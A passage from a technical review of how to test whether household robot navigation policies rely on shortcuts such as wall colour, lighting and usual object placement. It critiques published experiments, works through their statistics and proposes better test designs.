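where $d$ is the deceptive share and the two other terms are the success rates with and without deception. Suppose success were 30% after any nondeceptive change and 15% after any deceptive one, however many rooms had new paint. The averages for one, two and three rooms would be 30%, 22.5% and about 19%. They decline steadily although, in this made-up case, the number of repainted rooms has no effect at all.

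To test whether repainting more rooms does harm by itself, one can compare nondeceptive episodes with one, two and three rooms repainted, which Hoftijzer and colleagues plot separately. The same comparison is harder to interpret for deceptive episodes, because in a third of those with three rooms repainted, both wrong rooms have the learned colour. This can't happen when only two rooms change.

### Limits of the experiment

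The experimenters introduced the bias deliberately and made wall colour match room type perfectly. This suits a test of whether a policy like EmbCLIP can learn to follow wall colour, and they present the experiment as a proof of concept for biases that arise unintentionally. It does not show how often policies trained in ordinary simulated homes do the same. Any link between wall colour and room type in real homes would be much weaker than in these training houses. It would be useful to train separate policies in houses where 100%, 80% and 60% of kitchens are red, and look for the point at which the deceptive changes stop harming performance more than other changes do.

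The training data were also deliberately limited to twenty houses with identical furniture, so a policy could succeed without learning much about kitchens in general. Adding more houses painted by the same rule would not remove the cue. More varied furniture might even make paint relatively easier to learn from, because the objects would become harder to recognise and the walls would not. Nobody has run that comparison with this bias.

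The experiment has no control policy trained in houses where the three colours were assigned to rooms at random. Repainting the rooms should have little or no effect on such a policy's performance. Without this control, some of the 38 points could reflect ordinary fragility in a policy trained for 30 million steps in 20 houses. The results from the short deceptive episodes largely address this objection, but they do not show how many of the 38 points the shortcut caused.

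The experiment covers one architecture. The open-world version of EmbCLIP also succeeded much less often when the target's room changed colour, but it uses the same frozen encoder and training houses, so this only partly tests whether the result holds for other policies.

Hoftijzer and colleagues report one set of scores for each version and mention no repeated training run. Repeats matter because a number called the random seed fixes a run's random choices, including the starting weights of the trainable networks. Two runs that differ only in their seed can produce policies that score equally in the training houses but behave differently elsewhere. The 38-point fall is well measured for one trained policy, but how much it would vary across policies trained in the same way is unknown.

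### A 2026 test with repainted surfaces

No one appears to have published a repeat of the wall-colour experiment on a policy from 2025 or 2026, including policies built on large vision-language models. The closest study, *Toward Planning Representations That Separate Task Structure from Visual Content* (Srivastava, Sathish and Rao, 2026), also used ProcTHOR and changed one thing at a time, but it did not deliberately introduce a bias.

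The study trained each policy in a single house to reach a single object that never moved, then tested it in the same house with new materials on the walls, floors and ceilings. In the tests, the robot started from 25 positions that had not been starting points in training. Checks in the simulator confirmed that the reachable floor, the number of target objects and the starting points were unchanged. With five houses, eight types of policy and five random seeds for each combination, the study had 200 training runs.

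New surfaces lowered average success from 94% to 66%, while the other five changes, including clutter and replacement furniture, left it between 86% and 94%. These averages exclude five runs in which the policy never learned its training house. The comparison shows that these policies tolerated several unfamiliar changes but were particularly weak on new surfaces. The wall-colour experiment lacks a comparison of this kind.

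The average hides large differences between houses. Success fell from 96% to 87% in one house and from 90% to 32% in another. Each house had only one repaint, so the floor plan, the training materials and the new materials could each be responsible. Hoftijzer and colleagues' 30% is an average over five layouts, which could have varied as widely. Among the repainted houses, the overall shift in the image's colours had a rank correlation of only 0.11 with the loss of success, so a tester cannot assume that a subtle repaint will cause only a small loss.

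The drop also varied between policies. A policy with vision trained from scratch fell from 94% to 59%, while one using DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of pictures, fell from 92% to 72%. The best policy combined DINOv2 with a learned model of the effects of the robot's actions, and fell from 99% to 89%. These policies differ in several ways, so the scores do not isolate the cause, but they give reason to expect that a wall-colour result on EmbCLIP would change with the encoder.

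The study cannot show that a robot went to the wrong room because of the room's colour. None of the changes was deceptive, and an episode succeeded as soon as the target was visible within 1.5 m, without any stop action, so there were no wrong stops to count. Srivastava and colleagues also note that a policy trained in one house may partly memorise where the target is and use the walls to locate itself. Losing a landmark is a different failure from following a colour the policy had learned to associate with kitchens, but both lower the success rate.

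### Colour against shape in a maze

Researchers have tested repeated training runs much more thoroughly in a simpler setting. In 2022, Di Langosco and colleagues trained a policy to reach a yellow line in computer-generated mazes, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It generally went to the gem, so it had apparently learned to seek yellow things rather than lines. To find out why, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over 1,000 policies and ran over 10 million test episodes for *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023).

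The original test had a flaw. The simulator shrinks each image from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the policy receives it, which made the line vanish in about half of the mazes but the gem in only about a fifth. In many episodes, the red line that the policy seemed to reject was missing from its image. An apple at the far side of a kitchen could vanish in the same way, and a tester can check for this by viewing the images at the resolution the policy receives.

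Their simplified maze was always 5 × 5 with no dead ends, and its objects had pure colours and stayed visible. This cut a training run from about 40 hours on a graphics processor to about 40 minutes. They tested each policy on 1,000 new mazes, measuring episode length and the share of mazes in which the policy reached a given object first. A policy heading for one object crosses the other by accident about 20% of the time, so they treated 80% as a full preference. Episode length again helped them tell misdirected policies from incompetent ones, since a trained policy needed about 4 steps to reach an object and a random one about 96.

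They then trained 100 policies to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Given a red line and a yellow gem, most went to the gem. Given a green line and a yellow gem, many went to the line and others to the gem, and they mostly remained competent. If these policies had learned either "yellow" or "line" in the human sense, replacing the red line with a green one should have made no difference.

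Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose an explanation based on how computers store colour. Each image consists of three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is high in the red and green grids and zero in the blue one, so a policy can find a yellow line using either the red or the green grid, and training doesn't require it to use both. A policy that uses the red grid detects a yellow gem easily but a green line poorly, so it goes to the gem. For a policy that uses the green grid, the green line and the yellow gem are equally bright, but the line also has the familiar shape. On this account, the choice of grid is arbitrary and depends on the seed.

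To test the idea, they trained another 100 policies on plain black backgrounds and offered them a red line and a green line. The policies split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Those that favoured the green line also tended to favour a yellow gem over a red line, as the explanation predicts, but this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation between policies. The team also trained 100 policies on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected them to keep choosing lines. When offered a yellow line and a red gem, these policies also split about evenly, and the team could not explain why.

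Of 512 policies trained to reach a white line, only one was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A single training run can therefore misrepresent what a training procedure usually produces.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 policies in mazes to reach objects that combined one of three colours with one of four shapes, then had them choose between pairs of objects. Shape influenced the choices more than colour did, which they attribute to the type of image network. The choices were orderly enough that scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object was chosen more often in about 90% of the others, although training had never presented a choice between two goals. The study averages over many training sequences but ran each with only one seed, so it does not show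 how much the results for any one sequence vary between seeds.

The maze task differs greatly from navigating a home. In the maze, the policy sees everything from above and chooses between two visible objects, while a robot in a house uses wall colour to guess where an object it cannot yet see might be. The colour-grid explanation probably does not apply to EmbCLIP, because navigation training could not make its frozen encoder settle on one grid, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek note that real images rarely contain such pure colours. The dependence on the seed is more likely to transfer, because more than one cue led to the reward in the painted houses too. Training EmbCLIP several times would show whether it always settles on colour or only did so once.

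Brown and Young trained 96 of their policies on one goal and then on a second. Preferences for the first goal's features persisted after the second stage, even for features the second goal lacked. If navigation policies behave the same way, a policy that fails the test may keep some of its reliance on colour even after further training in houses with varied paint. A tester should therefore repeat the deceptive recolourings after any retraining.

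## Testing whether a policy depends on lighting

The light in a home changes far more often than the paint. When someone switches off a lamp or the sun moves round to another window, the same kitchen looks very different to a camera. The robot may then be unable to see the fridge in dim light, or the policy may have learned that fridges are in brightly lit rooms and send the robot to the brightest one. Several studies since 2025 have measured how much success falls when the light changes. Nearly all of them varied the amount of light but not which room was lit, which limits what they can show about whether a policy uses brightness to choose a room.

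### Dimming the lights in VLN-PE

Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, built VLN-PE, a simulator in which robots walk or drive under realistic physics and can fall over or get stuck. They loaded the Matterport3D buildings into it and added a light of adjustable strength. A simulated humanoid then followed written directions with the light set to 5,000 units for daytime, with it set to 300 for night, and with a lamp on the robot as the light source. The lamp can cause reflections on the wall ahead while leaving the sides dark.

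The team compared three policies under all three lights. NaVid, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, receives only colour images. CMA (cross-modal attention) is a much smaller network that receives colour and depth. RDP, the team's own policy, also receives both and outputs a short path instead of single actions. The table gives their success rates on 1,347 routes in unseen buildings.

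| Policy | Input | Bright panel | Dim panel | Light on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaVid | Colour | 22.42% | 9.95% | 11.17% |
| CMA | Colour and depth | 18.78% | 17.37% | 17.04% |
| RDP | Colour and depth | 21.98% | 22.27% | 22.78% |

Dimming the panel lowered NaVid's success rate by 12.5 percentage points, or 56% of its original value. With the robot-mounted light, the rate fell by 11.3 points, or 50%. CMA's success rate fell by less than 2 points in either condition, and RDP's did not fall. With this many routes, the standard error of a difference is about 1.5 points, so chance could explain the changes for CMA and RDP but not those for NaVid.

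Under the dim panel, NaVid failed more often mainly because it got near the goal on fewer routes. The share of routes on which it came close enough at any point, whether or not it stopped there, fell from 27.32% to 12.47%. Its success rate was about four-fifths of that share in both lighting conditions, so it was nearly as good at finishing a route in dim light once it had come close. On the routes where it no longer got close, it might have missed or misread the landmarks in the instructions, or followed something else.

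All three policies did worse under the dim panel in buildings from the training split. NaVid fell from 21.58% to 14.59%, CMA from 21.12% to 19.02% and RDP from 23.86% to 20.52%. RDP's 3.3-point loss is within the sampling error for these 658 routes, but it is a reason not to call RDP immune to dim light.

### Whether depth explains the difference

Wang, Xia and colleagues attribute the difference to depth input. NaVid has only the colour image, which gets worse as the light fades, while the other two policies can still use distance measurements. This explanation is plausible, especially in a simulator, which can calculate depth from the building's geometry whatever the lighting.

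However, depth input is not the only difference between the policies. The team trained CMA and RDP on data from VLN-PE, but tested NaVid as its developers had released it because its training code was unavailable. The dim-light test therefore also put NaVid in a simulator it had not been trained on. NaVid also has nearly 200 times as many parameters as CMA, a different visual encoder and a different way of keeping information from past images.

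Another result in the study suggests that unfamiliar images are a particular problem for NaVid. The team tested it in a laboratory reconstructed by 3D Gaussian splatting, a method that represents a scene as a cloud of soft coloured blobs. NaVid turned continuously and succeeded in only 5.81% of episodes. The team suspects that the cause was rendering noise that people would not notice. If so, dim lighting could cause the same failure, even when enough detail is visible to follow the route.

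A cleaner test would be to train CMA twice on the same data, once with depth and once without, and then dim the panel for both versions. Blanking out the colour image in bright light would also help. If CMA still succeeded about as often, its stability in the dark would show only that it makes little use of colour, because a policy that ignores the colour image can't depend on lighting.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?*, give further reason to doubt that the lack of depth alone explains NaVid's fall. They tested two large colour-only policies, StreamVLN and JanusVLN, on unseen buildings in the Habitat simulator, darkening each camera image by about 80%. StreamVLN's success rate fell 4.3 points, from 56.9% to 52.6%, and JanusVLN's fell 4.0 points, from 60.5% to 56.5%. The team's own policy, StereoNav, which estimates depth from a pair of colour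 cameras, lost only slightly less, falling 3.8 points from 72.8% to 69.0%. Brightening the images lowered all three success rates by 3.2 to 3.5 points.

This comparison also has flaws. StereoNav receives images with a red marker showing where the goal is, so it may rely less on the rest of the scene than the other two do. Darkening a finished image is also milder than dimming a lamp. If a program multiplies every pixel value by 0.2, the 256 brightness levels shrink to about 50, but a white fridge remains brighter than the cupboard beside it by almost the same ratio. Little information is lost, so the test mainly measures how the policy copes with an unfamiliar image. In VLN-PE, by contrast, the light itself dropped by 94%. Motion blur harmed StreamVLN far more than darkening did, cutting its success rate from 57.0% to 35.3%.

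Colour-only policies can therefore tolerate some darkening, and NaVid's collapse under one simulator's dim panel does not show how such policies behave in general.

### Comparing three encoders in one room

The policies in VLN-PE are hard to compare partly because they have so little in common. In *LCLA*, Subedi, Haroon and colleagues (2026) changed the visual encoder and kept the rest of the design the same. They first trained an expert policy on geometry alone, such as the direction of the goal and the distance to obstacles, and froze it. They then trained a small network to translate the output of a frozen image-and-text encoder into the expert's internal numbers, so that the expert could drive the robot from camera images. They used CLIP, which EmbCLIP also uses, and two later encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2.

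The team trained in one simulated room and tested in another with 12 targets, running 30 episodes per target. They varied the overall light over five levels, with these success rates:

| Encoder | Very low | Low | Default | High | Very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 53.8% | 63.9% | 62.5% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| SigLIP | 64.6% | 71.3% | 77.1% | 71.9% | 75.0% |
| SigLIP2 | 70.9% | 78.5% | 80.5% | 84.8% | 81.4% |

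A policy's robustness to lighting is better measured by how much success it loses as the light changes than by its success rate at each light level. By that measure, the results of Subedi and colleagues do not support the lighting part of their conclusion that the stronger encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, are substantially more robust to changes in lighting and viewpoint. Both had higher success rates than CLIP at every light level, including the default. From default to very low light, CLIP's success rate fell by 8.7 percentage points (13.9% of its original rate), SigLIP's by 12.5 points (16.2%) and SigLIP2's by 9.6 points (11.9%). SigLIP therefore lost more than CLIP in both points and percentage of its original rate, while SigLIP2 lost less than CLIP only as a percentage.

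The results do not establish the opposite ranking either, because the largest difference between any two falls, 3.8 points, is smaller than its standard error of about 5. The falls themselves are probably real, since each has a standard error of only a little over 3 points with about 360 episodes per condition. Someone choosing an encoder for a dim building could reasonably prefer SigLIP2, because it succeeded most often in very low light, but these results give no reason to expect its success rate to fall less than the others' when the lights are dimmed.

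In the study's task, the target is visible and reachable from the start, so the robot never has to guess which room to search. Each policy still lost between 9 and 13 points in very low light, even after training on images with random changes in colour and contrast. A learned link between bright light and kitchens could not have caused these losses. A loss of similar size in a full search task is therefore no evidence of a lighting shortcut, although the study's authors do not discuss this implication.

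### Low light as a camera fault

Other researchers treat darkness as one of many things that can go wrong with a camera. An early example is RobustNav, a benchmark that Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues published in 2021. According to *NavTrust* (Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2026), policies tested on RobustNav performed much worse under visual and motion disturbances, but the benchmark did not cover faults in depth sensors. RobustNav remains the starting point for this kind of test, though newer systems have replaced the policies it measured.

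*NavTrust* tests seven recent ObjectNav and VLN systems with eight faults in the colour image and four in the depth image. Its low-light condition uses a graded mask to darken some parts of the image more than others. A second version adds the grain that a camera sensor produces in poor light, and it caused the largest average loss among the colour-only systems. The success rate fell by about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL, an ObjectNav policy (apparently percentage points).

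Low light changed the success of VLFM, another ObjectNav system, by at most a couple of points. VLFM uses depth to build a map of the home and marks the frontiers, where explored space meets unexplored space. A vision-language model called BLIP-2 scores how promising each frontier looks for finding the target, and the robot drives to the highest-scoring one. Jiang and colleagues attribute VLFM's small change in success to BLIP-2's training on varied real images and to VLFM's separation of mapping from recognition.

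Depth probably also explains much of VLFM's stability in the dark. When the team added random noise to the depth image, VLFM's success rate fell from 50% to 0%, and that of L3MVN, which also explores using a depth map, fell from 50% to 2%. A good map leads the robot into new rooms even if the scores from the dark images are poor, and in a small home the robot may reach the bed in whatever order it visits the frontiers. One could check this by running VLFM in bright light with randomly chosen frontiers. If it succeeded nearly as often, its stability in the dark would be little evidence of how well BLIP-2's scores guide the search. The colour images must still be of some use in the dark, because VLFM needs them to recognise the bed.

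Training a policy on dark images and testing it again can help show whether such images have lost information or are merely unfamiliar. Jiang and colleagues retrained ETPNav, a VLN system that uses colour and depth, on images with the benchmark's faults. It then succeeded in 59% to 62% of low-light episodes without added noise, depending on the augmentation method, compared with 65% on clean images before retraining. The dark images and depth measurements together must therefore have contained nearly everything the system needed. The recovery does not rule out a shortcut, because training in varied light could also have weakened one.

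The team tried two of the systems on a real robot in a laboratory, still adding the faults to its colour images. Both reached the goal in 25 steps with clean images. With noisy low-light images, ETPNav needed 50 steps and Uni-NaVid, which uses only colour images, failed. This agrees with the simulations, but one route is too few to estimate how often either outcome would occur.

### Lighting chosen to make the robot fail

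Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, asked how badly ordinary household lighting could disrupt a robot in the worst case. They tested two policies, SPOC and FLaRe, in AI2-THOR homes with a single light whose brightness they controlled. Their main measure is the share of episodes that succeeded in normal light but failed after the change. The tasks were finding an object, fetching one and visiting every room. The results for finding an object were:

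| Change to the home | SPOC | FLaRe |
|---|---|---|
| Random brightness | 23% | 12% |
| Brightness chosen to cause failure | 60% | 47% |
| Chosen brightness, with the light also switched on and off | 96% | 53% |
| Wall textures chosen to cause failure | 55% | 38% |

Across all three tasks, 53% to 100% of the episodes that had succeeded in normal light failed when the chosen brightness was combined with switching. These failure rates are serious for a robot that someone might deliberately try to mislead, but they are much less informative about ordinary home lighting, because the lighting was adapted to each episode to make the robot fail.

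Simple arithmetic shows how much this selection can matter. Suppose a random brightness spoils 23% of SPOC's successful episodes and each new brightness is an independent attempt. The share that fails at least once in four attempts is then

$$1-(1-0.23)^4 \approx 0.65$$

which is more than the 60% in the table. For FLaRe, five attempts at 12% each give 47%. Real attempts are not independent, since some episodes are easy in any light. But the calculation shows that a high worst-case figure does not require any one brightness to be especially harmful. For typical conditions, the random-brightness row is the better guide. Even that row may overstate the effect of light, because a policy that chooses actions partly at random will sometimes fail an episode it passed before. The study gives no figure for repeat runs in unchanged light.

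The same caution applies to the team's preliminary experiment, which tested SPOC on 200 object-finding episodes at each of 21 brightness levels. The success rate rose and fell irregularly, and the best and worst levels differed by almost ten percentage points. If SPOC succeeds about half the time, each rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so chance alone could produce a gap that large between the highest and lowest of 21 rates.

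The one light affected the whole home in every condition. The study did not move a lamp from one room to another, so it cannot show whether either policy uses a light's position to decide where to go.

### What a fall in dim light can prove

None of these studies reports a robot that steered towards a lamp, a window or a shadow. Such behaviour would have been hard to detect, because the studies changed the light everywhere at once or altered the camera image.

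Dimming all the lights equally is an unreliable test of whether a policy depends on lighting. Suppose kitchens were twice as bright as other rooms in training, and the policy learned to look for a fridge in the brightest room. If a tester cuts all the lights by 90%, the kitchen is still twice as bright as the bedroom, so the robot may go straight to it and pass the test even though it relies entirely on lighting. Another policy that has never used light as a cue could fail the same test because it can't see the fridge.

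*NavTrust*'s mask is no better for this purpose. It darkens part of the camera image rather than part of the home, so the darkness does not mark any particular room.

The robot-mounted light in VLN-PE comes closer to removing the cue, because it makes nearby surfaces bright and distant ones dark in every room. A policy that searched for bright rooms should do worse with this light than with a dim panel that preserves the differences between rooms. NaVid did slightly better with the robot-mounted light (11.17% against 9.95%). This result does not establish whether NaVid searches for bright rooms, because the difference is within the sampling error and the VLN-PE buildings are scans that retain some of their original lighting under every setting.

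For most of these results, the fall in success could still be due to lost information, unfamiliar images or a cue in the wrong place. *LCLA* is the exception, since its robots did not have to search for the right room. For the others, the next step is to find out whether the training homes contained a lighting cue that a policy could have learned. A tester can place a virtual camera in each room, record the average brightness and colour of the light, and compare the room types. If kitchens and bedrooms do not differ, there is no such cue to test. They may differ a great deal if a generator sets the lamps by room layout, as *HomeWorld* does.

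Lamps need separate treatment because they are objects as well as light sources. A bedside lamp is good evidence of a bedroom even when it is off, and a policy that uses it this way has learned a semantic prior. A policy that follows the lamp's light may be relying on a shortcut, because the light changes whenever someone turns the lamp on or off.

### Moving the light to another room

A decisive test would use a deceptive change, as in the wall-colour experiment, by moving the light that marked the target's room to another room and seeing whether the robot follows it. However, taking light away from the kitchen also makes the fridge harder to see, so every room must stay bright enough for the robot to recognise objects equally well.

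To find out whether a policy can learn the shortcut, the experimenter could train it in composed three-room houses where the ceiling lamps are identical except that the kitchen's is twice as strong. To test an existing policy, the experimenter would use whatever lighting difference they had measured between rooms in its training homes. If the rooms differ only in the colour of their light, such as warmer light in bedrooms, the test can move the warm light to other rooms and leave the brightness unchanged.

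Before the main test, the robot should start in the kitchen with the fridge in view, once under each of the two light levels. Subedi and colleagues studied this situation. If the robot reaches the fridge equally often under both, the weaker light doesn't obscure anything it needs to see. If not, the experimenter should raise both light levels and repeat the check. The exposure should stay fixed, because a camera or renderer that adjusts it automatically can hide the difference in brightness between rooms.

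The robot then starts from a hallway, at equal distances from the doors, and looks for the fridge under four lighting arrangements:

| Lights in the test house | If the policy follows the brighter room | If it only copes badly with unfamiliar light |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen brighter, as in training | Normal success | Normal success |
| All rooms dimmer by the same proportion | Little change | Success falls |
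| All rooms equally bright | Longer searches, with no wrong room favoured | Success may fall, with no wrong room favoured |
| Another room brighter than the kitchen | The robot tends to enter the brighter room first | Success may fall, with no preference for the brighter room |

Researchers have already run tests like the one in the second row. It is useful here as a control because it makes the images unfamiliar without moving the cue. The test in the last row determines whether the policy depends on lighting. In this test, the brighter room should be the bedroom in half of the episodes and the living room in the other half, so that a general preference for one room is not mistaken for a preference for light.

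The room that the robot enters first is a better measure than the success rate. A robot might look into the bright bedroom, find no fridge and then succeed in the kitchen. The success rate would miss this detour, although SPL would drop. First entries also provide more data, because every episode in which the robot enters a room has one, whereas only some episodes end with a stop in the wrong place. Suppose that, when the robot first enters one of the two wrong rooms, it picks the brighter one 65% of the time. About 85 such episodes, if independent, would give an 80% chance of distinguishing this from an even split. To make the episodes close to independent, the test should use many floor plans, and preferably several training runs.

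This design needs small changes to test whether the policy relies on windows or shadows. For windows, the experimenter can move the sun so that daylight enters a different room, then adjust the lamps until all the rooms are equally bright overall. For shadows, changing a lamp's direction while keeping its strength the same is enough. If the policy depends on either cue, the robot's first choice of room should follow that cue.

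Some newer systems would make the choice easier to observe. *3DGSNav* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that records the home by Gaussian splatting, renders a view towards each place it could explore next, and has a vision-language model reason in words before picking one. An experimenter could log that pick under each lighting arrangement before the robot moves. If the written reasoning mentions a bright doorway, this suggests that lighting influenced the choice, but it would still need testing because the stated reason may not be the actual one. The lights should also stay the same throughout an episode, or the robot's record will combine colours from before and after the change.

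Lighting is more practical to test than wall colour or furniture because a tester can change it within minutes, even in a real home. Dimmable bulbs and a light meter are enough to make the bedroom brighter than the kitchen while keeping both well lit. If the policy sends the robot to the bedroom to find a fridge, then to the kitchen once the light levels are swapped, it is choosing the brighter room.

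## Testing whether a policy depends on where objects usually are

A good policy should behave much the same after someone repaints a wall or moves a lamp, because the correct route to the fridge hasn't changed. If someone moves the fridge to the bedroom, the correct route changes, and a robot that looks in the kitchen first will take longer to find it. Looking there first is still reasonable, because most fridges are in kitchens. This makes placement the hardest cue to test. The tester has to weigh the time a robot saves in ordinary homes by relying on usual placement against the time it loses in unusual ones, and distinguish a reasonable detour from a failure to look anywhere else.

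### What placement knowledge saves and costs

Consider a home with three rooms that are equally far away and take equally long to search. A robot that tries them in random order searches two rooms on average before it finds the kettle. A robot that always tries the kitchen first searches one room if the kettle is there and 2.5 on average if it is not. Starting with the kitchen therefore saves one room's search in the first case and costs half a room's search in the second. It pays overall if the share of homes with the kettle in the kitchen is above

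$$f^* = \frac{c}{s+c} = \frac{0.5}{1+0.5} = \frac{1}{3}$$

where $s$ is the saving and $c$ the cost. The robot finds the kettle in either case. If it has enough steps to search all three rooms, sound use of a semantic prior lowers SPL in an unusual home but does not lower the success rate.

There is evidence that knowing where objects usually are also reduces searching within a single room. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) calculated how much of a real room a search would cover before reaching its target. A prior built from real room layouts reduced this area compared with treating every position as equally likely. Placements generated by two large language models gave less than a third of that reduction, so the benefit depends heavily on the source of the prior.

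A planner can also allow for wrong guesses about where the target is. *SEEK* (Ginting, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner that estimates the probability of finding the target in each room, then plans a search that accounts for the distances involved and the chance that a room does not hold the target. In simulations, it searched more efficiently than the classical and language-model planners it was compared with. EmbCLIP stores no explicit probability for each room, so a tester has to infer from its routes which rooms it associates with the target.

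Comparing a policy's results on different kinds of target is a poor substitute for moving a target. *RTNav* (2026), an ObjectNav system, has a relatively high SPL when it searches for couches, probably because they are large and stand in predictable rooms. Zheng and colleagues' 3DGSNav likewise makes most of its reasoning errors on targets such as plants, which can be anywhere. But a couch is also easier to recognise than most plants, so we can't tell from these results how much of the difference is due to predictable location and how much to easier recognition.

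### The layout gap

Zhang, Song and colleagues proposed a way for a robot to estimate, during an episode, whether what it has learned about object placement applies to the home it is in (*Layout-based Causal Inference for Object Navigation*, 2023). Newer systems have surpassed the policies they worked with, but their method defines an unusual layout more explicitly than most.

"Layout" here means which kinds of object appear together in one camera view, without recording rooms or distances. For each kind of object, the method counts how often every other kind appears in the same view. All counts start at 1 and increase as a robot moves at random through the training rooms. In a new home, an object detector identifies the objects in each view, and the method adds them to the counts. The counts for one kind of object define a Dirichlet distribution over the proportions in which the other kinds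 appear with it. This distribution narrows as the counts grow.

The layout gap at step $t$ is

$$D_t = \tanh\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_i+n_i)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha_i)\bigr)\right)$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds of object, $\alpha_i$ holds the counts for kind $i$ before the current view, and $n_i$ holds the companions that the view adds. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The tanh function squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1.

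Suppose the method tracks only the kettle, and the only objects that can appear with it are stove burners and pillows. In training, the kettle appeared with eight burners and no pillows, so the counts are 9 and 1. In one home, the robot sees the kettle in the kitchen beside two burners. In another, it sees the kettle in a bedroom beside two pillows, then sees the same corner from a second angle.

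| View of the kettle | Counts before (burners, pillows) | Counts after | KL | Layout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen, two burners | 9, 1 | 11, 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Bedroom, two pillows | 9, 1 | 9, 3 | 0.97 | 0.75 |
| Bedroom, second angle | 9, 3 | 9, 5 | 0.37 | 0.36 |

At the first view, the gap measures how much the present home differs from what training led the method to expect. In the last row, the counts already include the first bedroom view, so the gap has halved even though the kettle is still in an odd place. After the first view, the gap therefore measures how surprising the latest image is rather than how far the whole home departs from the training homes. Zhang and colleagues show that the average gap falls during an episode, which they interpret as the knowledge adapting to the home.

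A threshold that works for the formula above will not work for the step-by-step algorithm in Zhang and colleagues' supplement. The formula averages over all kinds of object, while the algorithm sums over them and omits the tanh. With 20 kinds of object, most of them absent from the view and contributing nothing, the kettle's 0.97 adds less than 0.05 to the average but the full 0.97 to the sum.

### Subtracting the effect of past experience

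Zhang and colleagues use "experience" for the numbers in which a policy combines the current view and the target by means of associations it learned in training. The policy also receives the view and the target directly. At each step of a test episode, their correction works as follows:

1. The policy computes its ordinary scores for the possible actions, $a_t$.
2. It computes a second set of scores, $\bar a_t$, with zeros in place of the direct view and target but with the experience numbers unchanged. These scores show which action experience favours by itself.
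3. The method calculates the layout gap and subtracts a threshold of 0.5. If the result is negative, it uses zero.
4. It multiplies the second set of scores by this result and subtracts them from the first set:

$$a_t^{\text{corrected}} = a_t - \max(0,\ D_t - 0.5)\,\bar a_t$$

For example, a robot looking for a toaster sees a kettle in a bedroom, where the gap is 0.75 and the weight is therefore 0.25. The ordinary scores are 2.0 for approaching the kettle and 1.8 for turning to the door, while the scores from experience alone are 1.5 and 0.3. Subtracting 0.25 times the experience scores from the ordinary scores gives 1.625 and 1.725, so the robot turns to the door. In the kitchen, the gap is only 0.02 and the scores don't change.

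The second step works only if the policy was trained with its direct inputs sometimes hidden. When Zhang and colleagues replaced those inputs with zeros in an ordinary trained policy, it succeeded in 25% of episodes on experience alone, and the correction added only about one percentage point to the full policy's success rate. When they hid the direct inputs at random during training, experience alone reached 68%, against 71% for the full policy, and the correction added 3.6 points. The robot still had information about its surroundings when it relied on experience alone, because the experience numbers are computed from the real view and the real target. Those numbers contain everything the network has learned to associate with the target, so the subtraction weakens useful semantic priors as well as shortcuts.

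### Results in AI2-THOR, RoboTHOR and Habitat

Zhang and colleagues added their method to several existing policies. ORG learns which objects tend to be near each other, HOZ learns similar relations between regions of a home, and SemExp builds a map of labelled objects.

| Policy | Test homes | Success without the method | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORG | AI2-THOR | 66.53% | 74.85% |
| HOZ | AI2-THOR | 70.38% | 75.05% |
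| ORG | RoboTHOR | 29.64% | 39.27% |
| HOZ | RoboTHOR | 32.27% | 42.13% |
| SemExp | Gibson scans in Habitat | 65.35% | 66.96% |
| EmbCLIP | RoboTHOR | 52.22% | 57.37% |
| EmbCLIP, trained first in ProcTHOR | RoboTHOR | 66.39% | 67.73% |

The subtraction may account for only part of each gain, because the method also feeds its running estimate of the layout into the policy. On the AI2-THOR validation rooms, that estimate raised ORG's success rate from 66.5% to 71.4%, and the subtraction raised it further to 75.0%. Subtracting experience in full at every step instead gave 69.2%, lower than with the estimate alone, so the policy's experience was helping it on average.

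The gain was small for SemExp, and Zhang and colleagues attribute this to how little of that system is learned. The gain was also small for EmbCLIP after training in 10,000 ProcTHOR houses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that more varied layouts make the agent's experience more general, although all of those houses follow the same placement rules.

These results suggest, but do not establish, that the policies relied on usual placement. Across targets and test rooms in AI2-THOR, ORG generally succeeded more often when the objects accompanying a target resembled those in training, and the method helped most with targets whose accompanying objects differed. In the failed episodes that Zhang and colleagues illustrate, ORG often stopped beside objects that had frequently accompanied the target in training, which looks like a shortcut. However, they chose these examples and did not count how many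 failures ended that way. They also never moved an object while keeping the rest of a room fixed, so the targets with unfamiliar companions may have been harder for other reasons. A useful control would apply the same amount of subtraction at random moments. If success rose just as much, the layout gap would not explain the method's improvement.

AI2-THOR episodes also take place in a single room, so the results can show where in a kitchen the robot looks for a kettle but cannot show whether it would search the bedroom.

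### Guessing by clutter

Placing objects at random does not remove every placement cue. In *Memo*, Gupta, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained robots to find a series of small household objects in the same home, with each object on a randomly chosen surface such as a table or counter. They replaced an earlier project's 333 training episodes with 11,100 new ones and put fewer objects in each home, because a robot could otherwise get by through guessing, heading for rooms with more clutter and surfaces, where it would probably come across the target.

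If half of a home's surfaces are in the kitchen, each object has a 50% chance of being there. With three copies of the target in the home, the chance that at least one is in the kitchen is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. A robot could exploit this by searching the kitchen first, without knowing anything about the target. Using fewer objects reduces the number of copies and makes the guess less reliable, but the kitchen remains the best first choice.

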